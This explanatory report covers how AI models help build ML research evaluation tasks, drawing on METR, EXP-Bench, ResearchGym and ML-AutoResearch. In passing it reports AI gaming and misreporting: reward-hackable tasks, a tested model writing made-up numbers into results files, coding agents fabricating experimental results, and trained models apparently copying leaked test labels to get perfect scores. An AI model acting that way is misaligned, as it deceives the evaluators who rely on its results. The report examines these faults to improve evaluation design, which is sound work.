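# Using AI models to help construct novel ML research evaluation tasks

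## What an ML research task consists of, and why it is costly to write

Machine learning (ML) researchers look for better ways to train, adapt and understand programs that learn from data. AI systems built on large language models now do part of this work by writing training code, running experiments, reading the results and trying again. Developers and outside evaluators want to measure how well these systems do it, partly because a system that is good at ML research could help build its own successors faster. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring each one.

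Good tasks of this kind are scarce because the people who can write them are ML engineers and researchers, whose time is expensive. One way to ease the shortage is to have a language model draft some or all of the task. The *author model* drafts the task, and the *tested model* is the one whose ability the task should measure. They may be the same model or closely related models.

### The parts of a task

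Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, define a task as a tuple, T = (q, d, C, V):

- q is the specification, a written statement of the problem.
- d describes the dataset. It can be empty, since a task about strategies in a matrix game needs no data.
- C is the starter code: working files that include a simple baseline solution for the tested model to improve.
- V is the grader, a procedure that turns any submission into a single number.

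The tested model gets a limited number of rounds. In each round, it can read or edit files, run a command, or submit something for scoring. It may submit more than once, and its best score is its result on the task.

From here on, this report uses an invented example. Suppose a laboratory has trained 200 small models and logged each one's loss (the error that training reduces) throughout training. The tested model receives the first 10% of each loss curve, along with the final loss for 150 of the runs. It must predict the final loss of the other 50, the held-out runs. The score is the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between predicted and true final loss across the held-out runs, so lower is better.

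This problem is small, but a laboratory might want it solved, because predicting early how a run will end would let it stop the bad runs and save computing time. The specification doesn't prescribe a method. The tested model could fit a curve to each run separately, learn from the 150 finished runs what a promising start looks like, or combine the two.

The tuple has no slot for a solution that is known to be good, and an evaluation needs one. Say the baseline in the starter code has an error of 0.20 and the tested model gets down to 0.08. That is an improvement, but is it most of the improvement available or a small part of it? If a *reference solution* reaches 0.05, then the tested model has closed 0.12 of a gap of 0.15, or 80%. (These numbers are invented too.)

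The reference solution also shows that the task can be done. Cai and colleagues ran GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, up to 256 times on each of 555 tasks that their pipeline had generated. On 72 tasks it never produced a valid solution, and on another 123 its valid solutions never beat the baseline. Cai and colleagues take this as evidence that the tasks reach the edge of GPT-5's ability, and some of them probably do. But GPT-5 would also fail if the baseline already had the best achievable score, or if the grader rejected good submissions. Without a reference solution, it is hard to tell these cases apart.

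Besides the grader, the *test harness* includes the computing environment, the split between visible and hidden data, and the limits on time and resources. Much of this is routine configuration, but a mistake in it can ruin a task. For example, the files that Cai and colleagues generate include a setting for whether a higher or a lower score is better. If that setting were reversed in the loss-curve task, the worst predictor would rank first.

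Some ML research tasks require more than a number. *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* (2026) describes 30 open-ended tasks in quantitative finance, robotics and pharmaceutical ML, which a language model wrote from industry job postings. Each prompt pairs a research objective with a list of deliverables: a written report, figures, a file of metrics and an index of the files produced. These tasks look more like a researcher's actual assignments than the loss-curve task does. They are also harder to score, because a written report has no mean absolute error and a person or another model has to judge it.

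### Why the solution must not be public

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of public text and code. If that data includes a task's solution, the tested model may reproduce it from memory, so a high score is not evidence that it can do research. *Contamination* means that the training data included the task, its solution, or a close variant of either. A *novel* task has no public solution.

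In *Bounty*, a call offering outsiders money for tasks, the evaluation nonprofit METR set out a demanding version of the requirement. Ideally, nobody has posted the solution, nobody is likely to post it later, and it is "not especially close to anything in the training corpus". A task author can search the web for the solution, but closeness to the training corpus is much harder to establish because outsiders seldom get to see the corpus. If current models don't appear to have memorised a task, METR considers that a good sign "but not completely reassuring".

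A task can also lose its novelty after it is written. If someone posts an answer on a forum, or releases a library that does the whole job in one call, a hard task can become easy even though the tested models are no better at research. METR therefore asked task authors to keep instructions and solutions off the public web, and its template for new tasks includes a warning to keep the code repository private.

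The call told task authors to turn off ChatGPT's history and check that Copilot, a coding assistant, could not train on their data. This precaution matters more now than it did then. Anyone who drafts a task with a hosted model sends the task, and often its solution, to the model's owner. If the owner trains on such conversations, drafting the task this way contaminates it.

### What METR asked of a good task

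METR marked the call as out of date in March 2024 and pointed authors to its Task Development Guide, whose menu now includes a page on pausing the bounty. The call is still useful as a list of what can be wrong with a task.

METR asked for tasks that would take a professional in the field at least six hours, and for some that would take more than 20. The score should run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit. A program should compute it if possible, though METR preferred a sound rubric applied by hand to an unreliable automatic grader. Blind guessing should not earn a good score. Much of the difficulty should come from ordinary practical problems, such as broken software environments and messy data, and less from one clever trick. The tasks in a suite should be hard for the tested model in different ways, because if they all depend on the same skill, a small improvement in that skill looks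 like a large gain in general ability.

The loss-curve task meets some of these criteria: it takes little compute to run, its score is continuous, and guessing doesn't earn a good score. But it looks too short, since a competent engineer might finish it in an afternoon, and it contains very little mess.

These requirements are also in tension, because the messiness that makes a task realistic makes it harder to specify and score. METR's suite has leaned towards clean tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current measurements, describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, and says they are "much “cleaner”" than most economically valuable work.

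Someone other than the author, with no inside knowledge of the solution, also had to test the task by working through it from the prompt alone and logging progress about every half hour. The author had to supply a step-by-step walkthrough, at least five example submissions of differing quality, and a note of which parts remained untested. METR was worried about bugs in the scoring function, graders that fail a correct answer over its format, ambiguous instructions, missing files, and accidental shortcuts. It expected this quality assurance to be "a substantial fraction of the total labor".

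### What it costs

The prices in the call give a rough idea of how much work METR thought each stage took. METR paid $20 for an idea that it developed further (paid as a 10% chance of $200) and $200 for a full specification. For a tested implementation, it paid three times what it would cost to hire a person to *do* the task, plus a bonus for tasks it especially wanted. For example, a task that would take an engineer ten hours at $100 an hour had a base price of $3,000, or $4,500 with a 50% bonus.

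At those prices, the idea and the specification together make up about 7% of the payment for a ten-hour task without a bonus. Prices don't necessarily reflect hours of work, and METR may have underpaid for ideas. But if the proportions are roughly right, an author model that only proposes research questions saves very little, because the expensive parts are the code, the grader and the testing.

A second cost is measuring how well people do, so that a model's score can be compared with theirs. RE-Bench, which METR released in 2024, has seven ML research engineering environments, and METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts at them by 61 experts. In one environment, the expert has to repair a neural network whose embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words inside it) have been scrambled in an unknown way. The 71 attempts add up to about 568 hours, or some 80 hours per environment. At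 $100 an hour, they would cost roughly $57,000, not including the cost of writing the environments.

Writing the tasks may well cost more than having people attempt them. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, the METR researcher David Rein estimated from memory that the human attempts for HCAST, METR's larger suite of software tasks, cost at least tens of thousands of dollars and possibly the low hundreds of thousands. He still called creating the tasks "the most expensive and difficult part", whether METR builds them from scratch or adapts real work from elsewhere.

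Tasks written with this much care still have faults. When METR (2026) revised its suite in January as Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of the 170 existing tasks and changed the definitions of 40 others, close to a third in total. The usual reasons were a confusing description, a grader with errors, or a task that was easy to *reward-hack*, meaning that a model could score well without doing what the author intended. Human experts had written and checked these tasks, so any fault rate for AI-drafted tasks should be compared with theirs.

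### Why the shortage is worse now

METR summarises a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled human time, at which the model succeeds half the time. Estimating it requires a suite with both tasks that the model passes and tasks that it fails. In a 2024 guide, METR thought it "fairly unlikely" that its suite, whose hardest tasks took experienced people up to a week, would become too easy too soon. Early in 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated".

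Long tasks are scarce. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. With so few long tasks, a handful of results can change a model's estimated time horizon substantially. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, raises the possibility that luck or overfitting on the longest tasks could distort the results. In April 2026, the newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. Since May, METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

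Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) state in their paper's title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and "are getting harder to measure". In November 2026, METR published an update that introduces far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review article.

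Longer tasks cost more, though. Under METR's old formula, a task that takes a person a month (160 hours at $100 an hour) would have a base price of $48,000. If the length of task that the best models can manage doubles every four months, as METR's earlier plot suggested, then the price of a task of that length also doubles every four months, rising eightfold in a year. METR surely never meant the formula to cover tasks this long, but it shows why evaluators would like a model to do some of the writing.

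### Three degrees of AI help

The November update contains one discouraging result about how much of the writing a model can take over. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful, though this account is at two removes from METR and the original verdict may have been milder. Designing a whole evaluation that a specialist would want is also harder than drafting a grader for a task the specialist has already thought of. The division of work between person and model therefore matters, and there are broadly three arrangements.

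**A person writes with a model's assistance.** The researcher who owns the 200 training runs has the idea for the loss-curve task, asks a model for a data loader and a grader, and reads what it writes. The researcher decides what is worth testing, is responsible for the errors, and knows the task well enough to notice many of them.

**A pipeline drafts tasks and a person reviews them.** The author model proposes the loss-curve task and dozens of others, each with a specification, code and solution, and the researcher accepts, amends or rejects them. Because the researcher first sees each task when it is finished, an error such as a wrong data split is easier to miss than it would be if they were writing the code themselves.

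In ML-AutoResearch, a language model picks the topic, proposes the task, and writes the starter code and the grader. Automatic checks decide which tasks to keep, and no person reads a task before it enters the pool. A task must run from start to finish and return a finite score. This requirement tests whether the code works, so a task can pass even if its grader measures the wrong thing.

Cai and colleagues built their pipeline to produce training material for other models, and its quality standard may be high enough for that purpose. A faulty task in a training set of hundreds wastes some computing time and perhaps teaches the model a bad habit. In an evaluation of 20 tasks, the same faulty task can shift the published result, and readers have no way of knowing. Training pipelines therefore provide good evidence about whether a model can write tasks that run, but weaker evidence about whether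 the scores on those tasks can be trusted.

For an evaluation, a person therefore still has to check the draft under either of the first two arrangements. If METR was right that testing is a substantial fraction of the labour, that work remains even if a model writes the first draft with no human effort. Testing could also take more work than before, because the person checking the task didn't write it.

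## Choosing a source for the task and drafting its specification

A pipeline can let the author model pick a topic and invent a research problem on it, as ML-AutoResearch does. More often, people give the author model an existing document to turn into a specification. The choice of document affects how close the task is to work that somebody wants done (realism), whether a solution is already public (novelty), and whether a submission can be compared with a known result (checkability).

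It is hard to get all three from one source. A published paper with code supplies a result that reviewers have examined, but the result is there for anyone to read, including whoever assembles training data. A question that a researcher hasn't answered yet has no public solution, but it may have no private one either. In rough terms, the usual sources compare like this:

| Source | Realism | Novelty | Checkability |
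|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers with code | Good for running experiments, poor for choosing them | Low | High: reported results and working scripts |
| Repository documentation | Ordinary work, but a small part of research | Low | High for whether the code runs, low for anything else |
| Competitions | Mixed: goal, data and metric come ready-made | Low once entrants post solutions | Very high: a metric and a table of human scores |
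| Workshop calls | Live topics, but no defined problem | Fairly high | Low |
| Job postings | Resembles a real assignment, with invented details | Fairly high | Low |
| Researchers' unpublished questions | High | High until publication | Depends on whether the researcher has an answer |
| A laboratory's own past work | High | High outside the laboratory | High if the records survive |

### How EXP-Bench turns a paper into tasks

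*EXP-Bench* describes in detail how Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025) drafted 461 tasks from 51 papers that appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two of the main ML conferences. Each task gives the tested model a research question, a short description of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. The model has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the tasks and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the matching code, and both were later among the tested models.

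The pipeline starts with papers that have public code and favours those with many citations and an active GitHub repository. Popularity is an easily checked sign that the code works. Favouring popular papers probably also selects ones that are discussed often in language models' training data.

Next, the author model looks for research questions in several passes. The pipeline first indexes the PDF, including its tables and figures. The author model then queries the whole paper for its main takeaways, which may be spread over several sections. It then reads the evaluation sections one subsection at a time, deciding whether each contains background on the set-up or a candidate question. It keeps the background for later prompts. Finally, it searches the full paper again, including the appendices, for details that the draft still lacks, because a preprocessing step that determines the result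 may appear only in an appendix.

The draft now has a question, a method and an expected outcome, but no code. An AI agent with a terminal, a PDF reader and a web browser searches the repository for the scripts that produce the expected outcome. Finding these scripts is much easier than writing the experiment, because they already exist and the agent has the expected outcome to guide its search. It returns a list of the scripts, with instructions for running them.

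The pipeline then runs those scripts in a clean container (an isolated computing environment) and compares the output with the paper's results. If the run fails, the agent refines or replaces its list of scripts. Once the scripts work, the agent traces through the code and describes its steps in plain English. A judge model later grades the tested model's code against these steps. The pipeline also copies settings such as hyperparameters (values researchers fix before training, like the learning rate) from configuration files into the specification.

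When the agent finds no matching scripts, a person validates the task by hand. A person also compares the finished text of every task with the source. Kon and colleagues put the human time at about 20 minutes per paper once the pipeline was working. With an average of nine tasks per paper, that is just over two minutes per task.

The last step is masking. For each attempt, the pipeline makes a fresh copy of the repository and removes the files that contain answers, such as the original scripts and the README. Deleted files can usually be recovered from the repository's history, so a monitor checks the tested model's logs for commands that retrieve earlier versions and for attempts to open the paper.

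Running the scripts is the strongest check in this sequence because it shows that a working solution exists and gives roughly the published result, which is more than ML-AutoResearch establishes for its tasks. But it doesn't test the written specification, and the scripts would run just as well if the specification were too vague to follow or contained the answer. Only the two-minute human check can catch those faults before the task enters the benchmark.

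### ResearchGym keeps the writing for people

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) also started from papers but gave the model a much smaller role. It collected 1,387 papers that had received awards or prominent slots at four conferences in 2025, a year chosen so that the papers would probably postdate the training data of the models to be tested. A filter like this stops working as newer models train on later data. GPT-5 read each paper and filled in a card recording details such as whether the evaluation is objective, whether the code is public and how much GPU memory the experiments need. People checked 100 of the cards.

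Simple filters on those fields removed surveys, theory papers, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed more than 24 GB of GPU memory. People then chose five of the remaining 90 papers, looking for objective grading, manageable running times and room for a tested model to invent its own algorithm.

They removed the proposed method from each of the five repositories and kept the datasets, baselines and evaluation scripts. They wrote the task descriptions by hand. Each description contains the research goal, the experimental constraints and a results table with blanks for the tested model's numbers. In one task, for example, the goal is to find a better way of splitting materials-science text into tokens (the units a language model reads), and the table has a blank for each of 12 sub-tasks, such as recognising the names of materials.

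They also put the withheld method back and confirmed that it reproduced the paper's scores with small deviations, so the task was achievable as packaged. People read through what remained after the method was removed to make sure that the starter code ran and that no hint of the method was left.

This seems to me a sensible way to divide the work.

If GPT-5 discards a good paper, dozens of candidates remain, and if it keeps a bad one, a person can reject it at the next stage. No later stage catches a mistake in the specification. The drawback of this approach is that the benchmark is small. With five tasks, one faulty task is a fifth of the benchmark, whereas in EXP-Bench it would be a negligible share.

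The two benchmarks also score different things. EXP-Bench compares the tested model's design, code and conclusion with the original authors'. ResearchGym runs the paper's evaluation scripts on the tested model's solution, so a solution can succeed with a completely different method from the authors'. An agent built on GPT-5 did this in one of 15 runs, beating both the baselines and the published solution. It didn't beat the baselines in any other run. A judge that compared the successful solution with the authors' steps might have marked it down.

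### Sources other than papers

Competitions need the least drafting because the organisers have already fixed the goal, data and metric. In *Towards Adaptive ML Benchmarks*, Jia, Qian and colleagues (2025) used a web-browsing agent to collect competitions from Kaggle and similar sites. GPT-4o then mapped each description onto a fixed set of fields, including the metric and any special instructions. Missing essential information is easier to notice as an empty field than in free text. They excluded competitions from before 2023 to limit contamination. They also excluded any that lacked public data or usable test labels, or whose scoring they could not replicate. The resulting benchmark, TAM-Bench, has 150 tasks.

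Kaggle doesn't release its test labels, so MLE-bench cut new test sets out of the public training data. To check them, it scored each competition's sample submission with both Kaggle's grader and its own, and the results were nearly identical. This agreement is good evidence that MLE-bench copied the metric correctly. It is weaker evidence that a strong solution would rank in the same place on both test sets, because sample submissions usually contain placeholder predictions.

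The drawback of competitions is that they settle much of the task in advance. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) surveys evaluations of AI on data science and finds that most focus on activities with a predetermined goal, such as building a model to predict a given target. Few test whether a system can explore a dataset and identify questions worth asking. A model that drafts tasks from competitions will reproduce this bias, even if it writes them well.

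Repository documentation leads to even narrower tasks, since it mostly explains how to get code running. SUPER, a 2024 benchmark by Bogin and colleagues, takes its tasks from repositories, including a subset that a model generated. Garikaparthi and colleagues class it as a test of reproducing research, scored by execution with a 30-minute limit.

Even a pipeline that starts from papers can drift towards this kind of task. One EXP-Bench task nominally comes from a paper on Zipformer, a new architecture for speech recognition, but the task is to build a small network that recognises recordings of the words "yes" and "no", a separate example in the same repository. The network must get under 1% of the words wrong. The expected result is one error in 240 words, and the threshold allows at most two. This is easy to check but has little to do with the research in the paper.

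Workshop calls are at the other extreme. *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) took 201 tasks from workshops at three ML conferences over three years, using each workshop's published overview and list of topics. An author model has almost nothing to draft, because the call serves as the specification. The call supplies no dataset, baseline or metric. The tested model must choose its own research question and write a paper on it, and two judge models mark the paper against rubrics for qualities such as novelty and soundness.

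Chen and colleagues recruited ten experienced reviewers and found that the AI judges agreed with a human about as well as two humans agreed with each other. That is reassuring about the judges, but the tasks still can't be checked the way a competition can. In about 80% of cases, the coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results. If the specification included a fixed dataset and a hidden test set, most such results wouldn't help the tested model, because the grader would compute the score itself.

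Job postings have the same weakness. The 30 tasks in *Recursive Harness Self-Improvement* come from three postings, ten from each. A posting describes the kind of work an employer will pay for but contains no data or results, so the author model has to invent the particulars. Judge models score submissions by comparing two at a time on criteria that include coverage of the deliverables, rigour and presentation. They can pick the better report, but both could be wrong.

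Researchers' unpublished questions are novel and don't have to be invented for the task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) used unpublished NeurIPS questions. The number of researchers willing to share work in progress limits the supply, and each question stops being novel when its paper comes out.

The loss-curve task comes from a laboratory's own past work. The laboratory has already trained the 200 models, so the true final losses exist and nobody outside has seen them. If the researcher tried to solve the problem at the time, there may also be a solution in an old notebook. The laboratory has to be careful when testing its own models, which may have been trained on its internal code and documents. The notebook can help with drafting the specification, but it is also a risk because the author model sees the solution while writing the task.

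### When the specification omits what the grader requires

An omission can make a task impossible. If the loss-curve grader requires a column called `final_loss` and the specification omits it, every submission fails. This is annoying but fairly harmless, since a run of zero scores makes people look for the cause.

Quieter omissions produce a plausible score. Suppose the author model asks for "the most accurate predictions possible" and leaves out the metric. Suppose also that nine in ten of the held-out runs end at a loss of 2.0, one in ten goes wrong and ends at 3.0, and the tested model has found no way to tell them apart in advance. If it minimises squared error, which is a common default, it will predict the average, 2.1, for every run. The grader uses mean absolute error, for which the best single prediction is the median, 2.0. The scores are:

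- Predicting 2.1: 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18
- Predicting 2.0: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.10

With the baseline at 0.20 and the reference solution at 0.05, as before, a prediction of 2.1 closes 13% of the gap and a prediction of 2.0 closes 67%. The tested model has the same information about the runs in both cases. With 2.1, it loses most of its score because it guessed wrong about the metric, which one more sentence in the specification would have stated.

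Kon and colleagues list several omissions they found in early drafts and then fixed in the pipeline. One set of instructions included the step "set appropriate model architecture parameters" when the task required particular values. Others referred to tables in the paper, which the tested model is not allowed to read, or required it to run a script that masking had removed. In each case, the author model had access to the paper and the full repository, which the tested model would not have.

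A subtler case survives in one of the finished tasks that they print. It concerns HEAL, a system that lets several vehicles pool their sensor data to detect objects, and the tested model has to measure how well detection holds up when the vehicles' positions and headings are slightly wrong. The instructions list four levels of position noise and four levels of rotation noise, and ask for results "for each noise level". The original script pairs the two lists, which gives four conditions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as the tested model, wrote a script that combined every level with every other, which gives 16. Both are reasonable readings. (It failed the task for a different reason: another of its scripts filled the results files with made-up numbers.)

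Faults like these also make the results harder to interpret. The most common implementation failure in EXP-Bench, at 39.7%, was leaving out an essential component. Kon and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the tested models, and it may mostly be one, but the same failure would be recorded if the specification had never mentioned the component.

### When the specification gives the method away

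Suppose the reference solution relies on a trick recorded in the researcher's old notebook. Runs with the same learning-rate schedule have loss curves of the same shape, so fitting them together gives a lower error. When the author model drafts the specification from the notebook, it includes the sentence "Runs that share a schedule tend to have similar curves" as background. Without that sentence, the tested model might have fitted each curve separately and stopped at an error of 0.08, closing 80% of the gap. With it, the tested model groups the runs and reaches 0.05, so the extra 20 percentage points measure its ability to follow a hint.

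The starter code can also contain the hint, for example in an empty function named `fit_runs_by_schedule`, so Garikaparthi and colleagues checked the code as well as the description.

The specification can include some background without hinting at the answer. A workable rule is to include what the researcher knew before starting the project and leave out what they learned by doing it. For example, a colleague starting on this problem would expect to be told which schedule each run used, so the data should include a column of schedules. The specification should not say that schedules matter, because that is a finding the tested model should have to make.

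An author model that works from a finished paper has trouble following this rule because papers report findings throughout. One early EXP-Bench question asked whether a forecasting method could achieve "around 34.64% lower MACs" than a rival (MACs are a count of arithmetic operations), so the question contained the measurement it asked for. The published HEAL task has a milder version of this problem. Its method description asks the tested model to discuss how three named design features contribute to the system's robustness, and the expected conclusion is that HEAL stays robust because of those three features. A tested model could write most of that conclusion without running anything. EXP-Bench notes that agents can reach plausible conclusions without a valid experiment, and it reports a stricter score that counts a conclusion only if the design is also correct.

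Adding missing details to a task specification can give the tested model hints. Kon and colleagues' list of faults includes both missing hyperparameters and steps that are too specific, and a pipeline could plausibly introduce one while correcting the other. The instructions for the yes/no speech task leave very little to decide, since they specify three convolutional layers, what follows each layer, the number of audio features, the optimiser, an approximate learning rate and about 15 epochs of training. But the marking requirements for the code also call for three convolutional layers, so if the instructions omitted that number, a tested model that met the accuracy target with two layers would lose marks.

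This problem comes from the grader, so better wording can't solve it. If the grader checks how the work was done, the specification has to include the method. If the grader checks only the result, as in ResearchGym and the loss-curve task, the specification can fully describe the data, metric, format and limits without describing the method. EXP-Bench's detailed instructions are reasonable for testing whether a model can carry out an experiment that someone else designed, but they reveal too much for testing whether it can find the method itself.

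Omissions and hints also need different people to catch them. Someone who has never seen the solution and works from the prompt alone, as METR required, will soon run into an omission but will probably miss a hint, because a hint only makes the task go more smoothly. Only a reader who knows the solution can spot a hint, by recognising part of the solution in the specification or starter code.

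## Generating starter code and repairing it until it runs

With a specification in hand, the author model has to write files that work. For the loss-curve task, the starter code must load the data, make some prediction for each of the 50 held-out runs, and save the predictions in the format the grader expects. A first draft might fit a straight line to the visible part of each curve and extend it to the end of training:

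```python
import numpy as np
import pandas as pd

curves = pd.read_csv("curves.csv")  # run_id, step, loss (first 10% of each run)
runs = pd.read_csv("runs.csv")      # run_id, schedule, total_steps, final_loss

rows = []
for _, run in runs[runs.final_loss.isna()].iterrows():   # the held-out runs
    c = curves[curves.run_id == run.run_id]
    slope, intercept = np.polyfit(np.log(c.step), np.log(c.loss), 1)
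    pred = np.exp(intercept + slope * np.log(run.total_steps))
    rows.append((run.run_id, pred))

pd.DataFrame(rows, columns=["run_id", "final_loss"]).to_csv(
    "submission.csv", index=False)
```

The code takes logarithms because losses usually fall fast at first and then slowly, which looks closer to a straight line on logarithmic axes. For example, if a run of 10,000 steps has a loss of 2.7 at step 500 and 2.5 at step 1,000, where the visible part ends, a line through those two points reaches 1.94 at the last step. If the run ends at 2.0, the error is only 0.06. Some runs go wrong later in training, which this extrapolation can't predict, and these could raise the average error to the 0.20 assumed earlier.

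Drafts like this often crash on the first run. If the logs begin at step 0, for example, the logarithm of the step is minus infinity and the fit fails. Most pipelines run the code, show the author model any error and ask for a new version.

### From a topic to a set of files

ML-AutoResearch is a good example because Cai and colleagues print their prompts and one complete generated task. They use GPT-5 as the author model throughout.

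GPT-5 first lists research topics, such as tabular anomaly detection or contrastive sentence embedding, in batches of 20. Each prompt includes the topics from earlier batches so that the model doesn't repeat them.

For each topic, GPT-5 then writes a short task description, picks a metric and proposes a dataset. Language models sometimes invent dataset names, so the pipeline searches Hugging Face, a site that hosts public datasets, and takes the closest match. If nothing is close enough, it drops the topic. Otherwise it fetches a few example rows and includes them in later prompts so GPT-5 can write code for the dataset's actual columns.

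GPT-5 next writes a configuration file containing the full specification, the time limit and the submission type, which can be a table of predictions, a trained model, a language model or a piece of Python code. The submission type determines which command starts the grader.

Finally, GPT-5 writes the starter code and the grader together. The prompt requires a baseline that runs without arguments and produces a valid submission, a grader that prints a numeric score, and a total running time under 30 minutes on one GPU. It also includes the instruction "Keep the baseline simple, leave room for the agent to improve it."

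Nobody has run any of the code yet, and a wrong assumption in the configuration may have spread to every file. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes a pipeline for generating command-line tasks, which avoids some of this problem by giving each stage the execution record of all the earlier ones. The pipeline can then detect a missing input file before the author model writes tests that depend on it.

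### Repair or restart

Cai and colleagues test each candidate in MLGym, an existing framework for running AI agents on ML tasks. The loop works like this:

1. GPT-5 attempts the task once, within a limited number of rounds.
2. If the attempt raises no exception and the grader returns a finite score, the pipeline accepts the task.
3. Otherwise, the pipeline saves the error log and draws a random number between 0 and 1.
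4. If the number is below a fixed probability, p_debug, GPT-5 rewrites the code with the error log in its prompt. This is a repair. If not, GPT-5 writes the code afresh from the specification and dataset, without the log. This is a restart.
5. The pipeline returns to step 1. After K failed attempts, it discards the task.

Cai and colleagues found that always repairing the code (p_debug = 1) tends to keep GPT-5 patching a flawed design it should abandon. Always restarting (p_debug = 0) throws away drafts that needed only a small correction. They report that values in between noticeably increase the number of accepted tasks, but they don't give the value they used or K.

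A small invented model shows why mixing can help and why K matters. Suppose half of all fresh drafts have a flaw that no repair will fix. Of the other half, one in five runs the first time, and each repair has a 60% chance of fixing the rest. The chance of ending up with code that runs is then:

| Strategy | Within 4 runs | Within 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 47% | 50% |
| Always restart | 34% | 57% |
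| Choose at random, half and half | 47% | 71% |

Repairing the first draft succeeds at most 50% of the time, because half of first drafts are beyond repair. Restarting from a new draft avoids this limit but is slow. With only four runs, mixing repairs and restarts does no better than repairing alone, so a pipeline with a small budget may not need restarts.

Some experiments support restarting, though on much easier programming tasks. In *The Debugging Decay Index*, Adnan and Kuhn (2025) had 18 models write short Python functions and correct them over several attempts. Most models lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts, though part of this decline may be because models fix the easy bugs first. In a more convincing second experiment, they gave nine models the same six attempts but cleared the conversation partway through, at an earlier or a later point. Accuracy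 rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons. One weak model went from 73% to 82%, while models that already solved over 90% of the problems gained three points at most. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved everything in about two attempts, leaving no room for improvement in accuracy. Current models would presumably do the same on these functions, but they have more chances to get stuck on an ML task with several files that must be consistent with each other.

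Each pass through the loop also requires running the whole task, including any model training. With tasks of up to 30 minutes and K = 8, a single candidate could occupy a GPU for four hours before the pipeline discards it. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) cuts execution time more than 13-fold by generating tasks with only 50–200 training examples each. Such small tasks suit the paper's purpose of training agents on huge numbers of runs, but they would make an evaluation less realistic, because many methods that work on large datasets have no advantage on 100 examples.

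Error logs help with only some kinds of bug. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) describes experiments in which error traces helped models fix syntax errors and references to things that don't exist, but gave little help with logic mistakes. It also covers an experiment on translating code between languages, in which every model's pass rate was lower after three rounds of repair than at the start. A logic mistake that doesn't cause a crash produces no error log, so it never triggers a repair.

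### What "verified" means

Of the 1,000 topics, 86 had no suitable dataset. The other 914 entered the loop, which accepted 555 and discarded 359. The *acceptance rate*, the share of candidates that pass every check, was 55.5% of all topics, or 61% of those with a dataset.

This figure depends on how many runs the pipeline allows as well as on how well GPT-5 writes tasks. In the invented model above, doubling the number of runs raises the mixed strategy from 47% to 71%, even though the author model is no better at programming.

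Cai and colleagues call the 555 tasks verified, and they say openly that this means only that one GPT-5 run on each ended without an exception and with a finite score. GPT-5 didn't have to beat the baseline, and apparently it didn't have to solve the task either. The 555 include the 72 tasks that it never validly solved in later runs, so the finite scores on those may have come from the unmodified baseline.

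The paper prints one task in full, picked at random, and it shows that a verified task can still have a lot wrong with it. The task uses HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. The tested model must answer each question and list the sentences that support the answer.

The worst fault is that the labels leak. The grader scores submissions on HotpotQA's validation questions, whose answers are public on Hugging Face. The baseline script downloads these answers along with the questions but doesn't use them. A tested model could add a few lines to the script to copy the answers into its submission and get a perfect score.

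The metric is also wrong, though less seriously. According to the specification, the task uses HotpotQA's official joint score, which combines precision (how much of the response is correct) and recall (how much of the correct answer the response contains). The official script multiplies the answer's precision by the precision of the supporting sentences, does the same for recall, and calculates an F1 score from the two products. GPT-5's grader instead calculates F1 separately for the answer and the sentences, then multiplies the two scores. If the answer has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, and the sentences have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, the official score is 0.50 but the generated grader gives 0.44. Nobody would notice the error from the scores alone, but it means they can't be compared with published results.

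The baseline involves no training. It answers "yes" to any question that starts with a word like "is" or "did", and otherwise gives the title of the first paragraph. Its joint score is 0.022 out of 1, so almost any real attempt will beat it. The task's time limit is five hours, although the prompt called for less than 30 minutes.

One task isn't enough to show how common such faults are among the 555, and Cai and colleagues had not released the others when they wrote the paper. But their results hint that leaked labels mattered. They trained smaller models on GPT-5's successful attempts and tested them on MLGym's own tasks. On CIFAR-10, a standard test of sorting small photographs into ten classes, the reported average implies that the trained 14-billion-parameter model got every image right in two of three runs; the third run was invalid. Before training, the model's only valid run scored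 73%. On an image-captioning task, the averages imply a perfect match with the human captions in two of three runs, which no captioning system achieves without access to those captions, because people word captions differently.

Copying the test labels would explain these numbers, though a fault in the scoring could also produce them. An attempt that copied the labels in a generated task would have passed the filter for successful attempts. Models trained on attempts by a weaker model, Qwen3-32B, got no perfect scores on these two tasks.

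### A repair can make the task worse

The loop selects for code that runs, but the quickest way to make code run isn't always the right one. In the loss-curve baseline, skipping the row for step 0 is a good way to fix the crash there. Deleting the logarithms also stops the crash, but it makes the fitted line straight on ordinary axes. The line then keeps falling at its early rate of 0.2 every 500 steps and predicts a final loss of −1.1 for the run described above. Losses in this task can't be negative, but the loop would accept −1.1 because it is a finite number.

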